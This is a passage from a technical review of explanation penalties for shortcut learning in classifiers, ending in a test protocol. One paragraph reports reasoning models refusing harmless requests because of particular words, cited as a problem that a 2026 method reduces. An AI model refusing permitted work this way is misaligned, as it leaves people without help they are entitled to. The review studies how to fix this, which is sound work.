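If the penalised networks lie on the curve, the score was only imprecise. If they rely on the shortcut more than unpenalised networks with the same attribution do, and the gap widens as the penalty gets stronger, optimising against the score has made it a worse measure of reliance. The networks with an uninformative shortcut show how much attribution remains when a network does not rely on the shortcut. Dembinsky and colleagues have published all their results, so much of this analysis may need no new training.

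Quintin proposes a harsher test, called "negative XIL". People first mark every feature in the data that could reveal the label. Training then penalises attribution on all of these features until the scores are close to zero. A network that still classifies well must be using information that the attribution method misses, so the best method is the one whose penalty lowers accuracy most. However, a penalty can also lower accuracy by making training difficult. A comparison with an equally strong penalty on random features would help rule this out.

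### Whether to penalise, diagnose or repair

The best case for penalties comes from settings with local shortcuts and usable masks. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, fine-tuned large image networks on everyday photographs. They used boxes around the objects, which are much quicker to draw than exact outlines. Their loss rewards the share of positive attribution inside the box, without requiring it to cover the box evenly. It kept the attribution maps focused on objects when the boxes were too large and when only 1 per cent of images had boxes.

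In one version of Waterbirds, every training image showed a bird on its matching background, but in the test images each kind of bird was equally likely to appear on land or water. Training with a small number of bounding boxes improved accuracy on these test images, so the benefit went beyond the attribution maps.

This loss is nearly the same as the Invariance objective, which raised shifted accuracy by at most 1.6 points on average in the clothing experiment three years later. The networks and attribution methods may explain the difference in results. Rao and colleagues used pretrained networks, including some B-cos networks, which are designed to compute each pixel's contribution to the output. Even those contributions differ from the effects of removing pixels, because the weights that B-cos networks apply change with the image.

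Dembinsky and colleagues accept that attribution constraints can be useful when the target map has a causal basis. They cite work on detecting cracks in materials, where the target came from the physical stress around the crack's tip. They object to treating any mask that looks sensible to a person as a description of what the model should use.

A more cautious approach is to use attributions only for diagnosis and correct the model in another way, such as by training on altered images. The scores can then still serve as a check, because they track the model's reliance on features as well as they did before. *Localising Shortcut Learning* moves toward this approach with an automated audit that statistically compares attribution maps to find regions linked to an attribute such as sex. Goodhart's law still applies to diagnosis to some extent. A developer who trains 20 networks and keeps the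 one with the cleanest map is also optimising the map, though far less intensively than gradient descent does.

Others would first make the attributions more accurate. Quintin came to favour training models to fit their saliency method, so that changing low-scoring parts of the input barely changes the output. This rules out some clearly wrong saliency maps but doesn't guarantee a correct one.

Ghitu and colleagues' results suggest that the kind of repair matters. Replacing the plain gradient in RRR with SmoothGrad changed worst-group accuracy by between −2.9 and +3.9 points across five datasets, well within the variation between runs. The best version of R4 on each dataset gained 9 to 18 points over RRR.

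SmoothGrad averages over noisy copies of the input, so its result can still be small when the model's response is steep in only a few places. R4 instead looks for the worst place, which requires examining altered inputs. The more successful repair therefore makes the penalty more like methods that train on altered inputs directly.

### How recent methods test behaviour

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 still train on attributions, and their tests differ a good deal in what they show about reliance.

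*From Attribution to Action* trains a classifier's Grad-CAM maps to match masks that a second network learns to produce. In its main behavioural test, the classifier is trained on one of four photograph collections and tested on each of the others. Across the 12 combinations, accuracy averaged 1.3 points higher than with standard training, but it was lower in four. The paper also measures how predictions change when the highlighted region is kept or removed, but it includes no test with a planted shortcut.

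Such a test would be especially useful here, because the second network learns to mark whatever makes the classifier confident in the correct label. If the classifier relies on a patch, the mask could include it, and the explanation loss would reinforce the shortcut.

On six of the eight datasets, the paper also reports lower accuracy with fixed masks from a general segmentation model than with no explanation loss, so its accuracy figures do not support its description of the masks as better.

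Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, argue that training on attributions is valid only if they reflect what drives the prediction. They replace Grad-CAM with a search that works in three steps:

1. Divide the image into regions, and repeatedly add the region that most improves a score based on the network's output.
2. Stop when the selected regions alone give the predicted class a score of 0.7.
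3. Flip or otherwise transform the image, and train the network to favour the corresponding regions in the same order.

Accuracy on transformed ImageNet images rose by 0.55 points for one network and 0.33 for another, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by up to 0.30 points. The gains were much larger on two attribution tests, which insert or delete regions in order of importance. These tests resemble the search, which also measures outputs with regions kept or removed. A network that always used the background could also satisfy the loss, because the background flips along with the object.

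*Shortcut Invariance* (2025) moves the penalty from pixels to an internal representation that separates features into different dimensions. The penalty on each dimension is proportional to the square of its correlation with the label. If a shortcut has a correlation of 0.9 and a relevant feature 0.3, the weights are 0.81 and 0.09, so the penalty on the shortcut is nine times as strong. The method needs no mask, but it could suppress the relevant feature if that feature had the higher correlation. Experiments on datasets including coloured digits and a medical image benchmark confirm that the method needs the features to be separated.

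### Language models and reward models

Since 2025, the behavioural evidence on explanation penalties for language has come from text classifiers. In Ghitu and colleagues' film-review test, the word "spielberg" or "jonah" revealed the label during training. BERT's worst-group accuracy was 0.1 per cent with standard training, 64.7 per cent with the RRR penalty and 83.0 per cent with the Adv-R4 penalty. The penalties helped greatly on average but not reliably, since the standard deviations between runs were 19.7 points for RRR and 12.3 for Adv-R4.

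The form of the penalty may explain part of Adv-R4's advantage. For text, the researchers penalised the gradient of the label loss with respect to the marked word's embedding, the numbers that represent the word. That gradient is close to zero when the model is confident and correct. A positive review that begins with "spielberg" would therefore add little to RRR's penalty even if the model relied on the name. If a word that Adv-R4 swaps in makes the model confidently wrong, the gradient becomes large and the penalty can act against that reliance.

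According to *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025), training text classifiers on human-marked words improved performance on new domains in some earlier studies but not in others.

Ferreira and colleagues' experiments also show why such gains should be interpreted cautiously. With the usual training on attention rollout, agreement with the marked words barely changed, from 27.9 to 28.7, but F1 on reviews from another source rose from 91.0 to 92.7. The F1 increase is only 1.3 standard errors, and if it is real, better agreement with the marked words is very unlikely to be the cause.

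*DeShortcut-Align* (2026) deals with larger language models, specifically reasoning models that refuse harmless requests because of particular words. It uses attributions to choose which words to change in extra training examples, rather than penalising the attribution scores. Choosing the words by gradient saliency or at random reduced these refusals, but the defence score, which measures resistance to harmful requests, was roughly 10 points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning. The paper's own scoring method reduced unnecessary refusals by over 20 points and preserved resistance to harmful requests.

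*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) trains language models to state which information influenced an answer. The training labels come from checking whether the answer changes without that information, so the target is based on the model's behaviour, not on an attribution score. A model can meet this target by accurately reporting a shortcut that it still relies on.

Reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, often favour long answers. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) tests for this by comparing the scores of longer and shorter answers with the same content. This would be a good test of an explanation penalty, but the paper uses a different kind of regularisation. No study since 2025 appears to have applied an explanation penalty to a reward model, or to a model that writes free text, and then measured how much the model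 still relies on shortcuts. The evidence on whether these penalties work therefore comes from classifiers.

### A test protocol

Five checks separate a real reduction in reliance from the other explanations for a clean map or a higher accuracy.

| Check | What a good result rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with and without the shift | The shortcut still costs as much accuracy as before | The gain may have nothing to do with the masks |
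| Ablation of the shortcut, with an unmarked region as a control | The map is clean but reliance has not changed | The network may use a substitute for the shortcut |
| An attribution method not used in training | Only the penalised score has improved | Both methods may share an error |
| Random masks of the same size and shape | Any penalty of this kind would have done as well | Correct masks may still miss other shortcuts |
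| Penalty strength chosen without the final test set | The gain comes from picking the best of several results | The chosen strength may not suit other data |

Weight decay alone may control much of the reliance on a shortcut, as Ghitu and colleagues suspected, so researchers should tune it as thoroughly for the unpenalised network as for the penalised one. They should also use the same rule to choose a checkpoint for both. Dembinsky and colleagues chose checkpoints by validation accuracy for unpenalised networks, but by the combined validation loss, including the explanation term, for penalised ones.

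The best way to choose the penalty strength is to use a validation set from a different hospital or source. If none exists, researchers can set a rule before they see any results on shifted data. They might use the strongest penalty that lowers ordinary accuracy by at most two points, or follow Ross and colleagues in making the penalty and the label loss similar in size.

The number of runs determines how small a gain the protocol can detect. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of two points, the difference between two averages of five runs has a standard error of about 1.3 points. That is small enough to clearly detect a 4.8-point gain but not a 1.6-point gain. About 20 runs of each kind would reduce the standard error to 0.6 points.

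Dembinsky and colleagues' clothing experiment comes close to the full protocol, but it still needs random masks and a separate shifted validation set.
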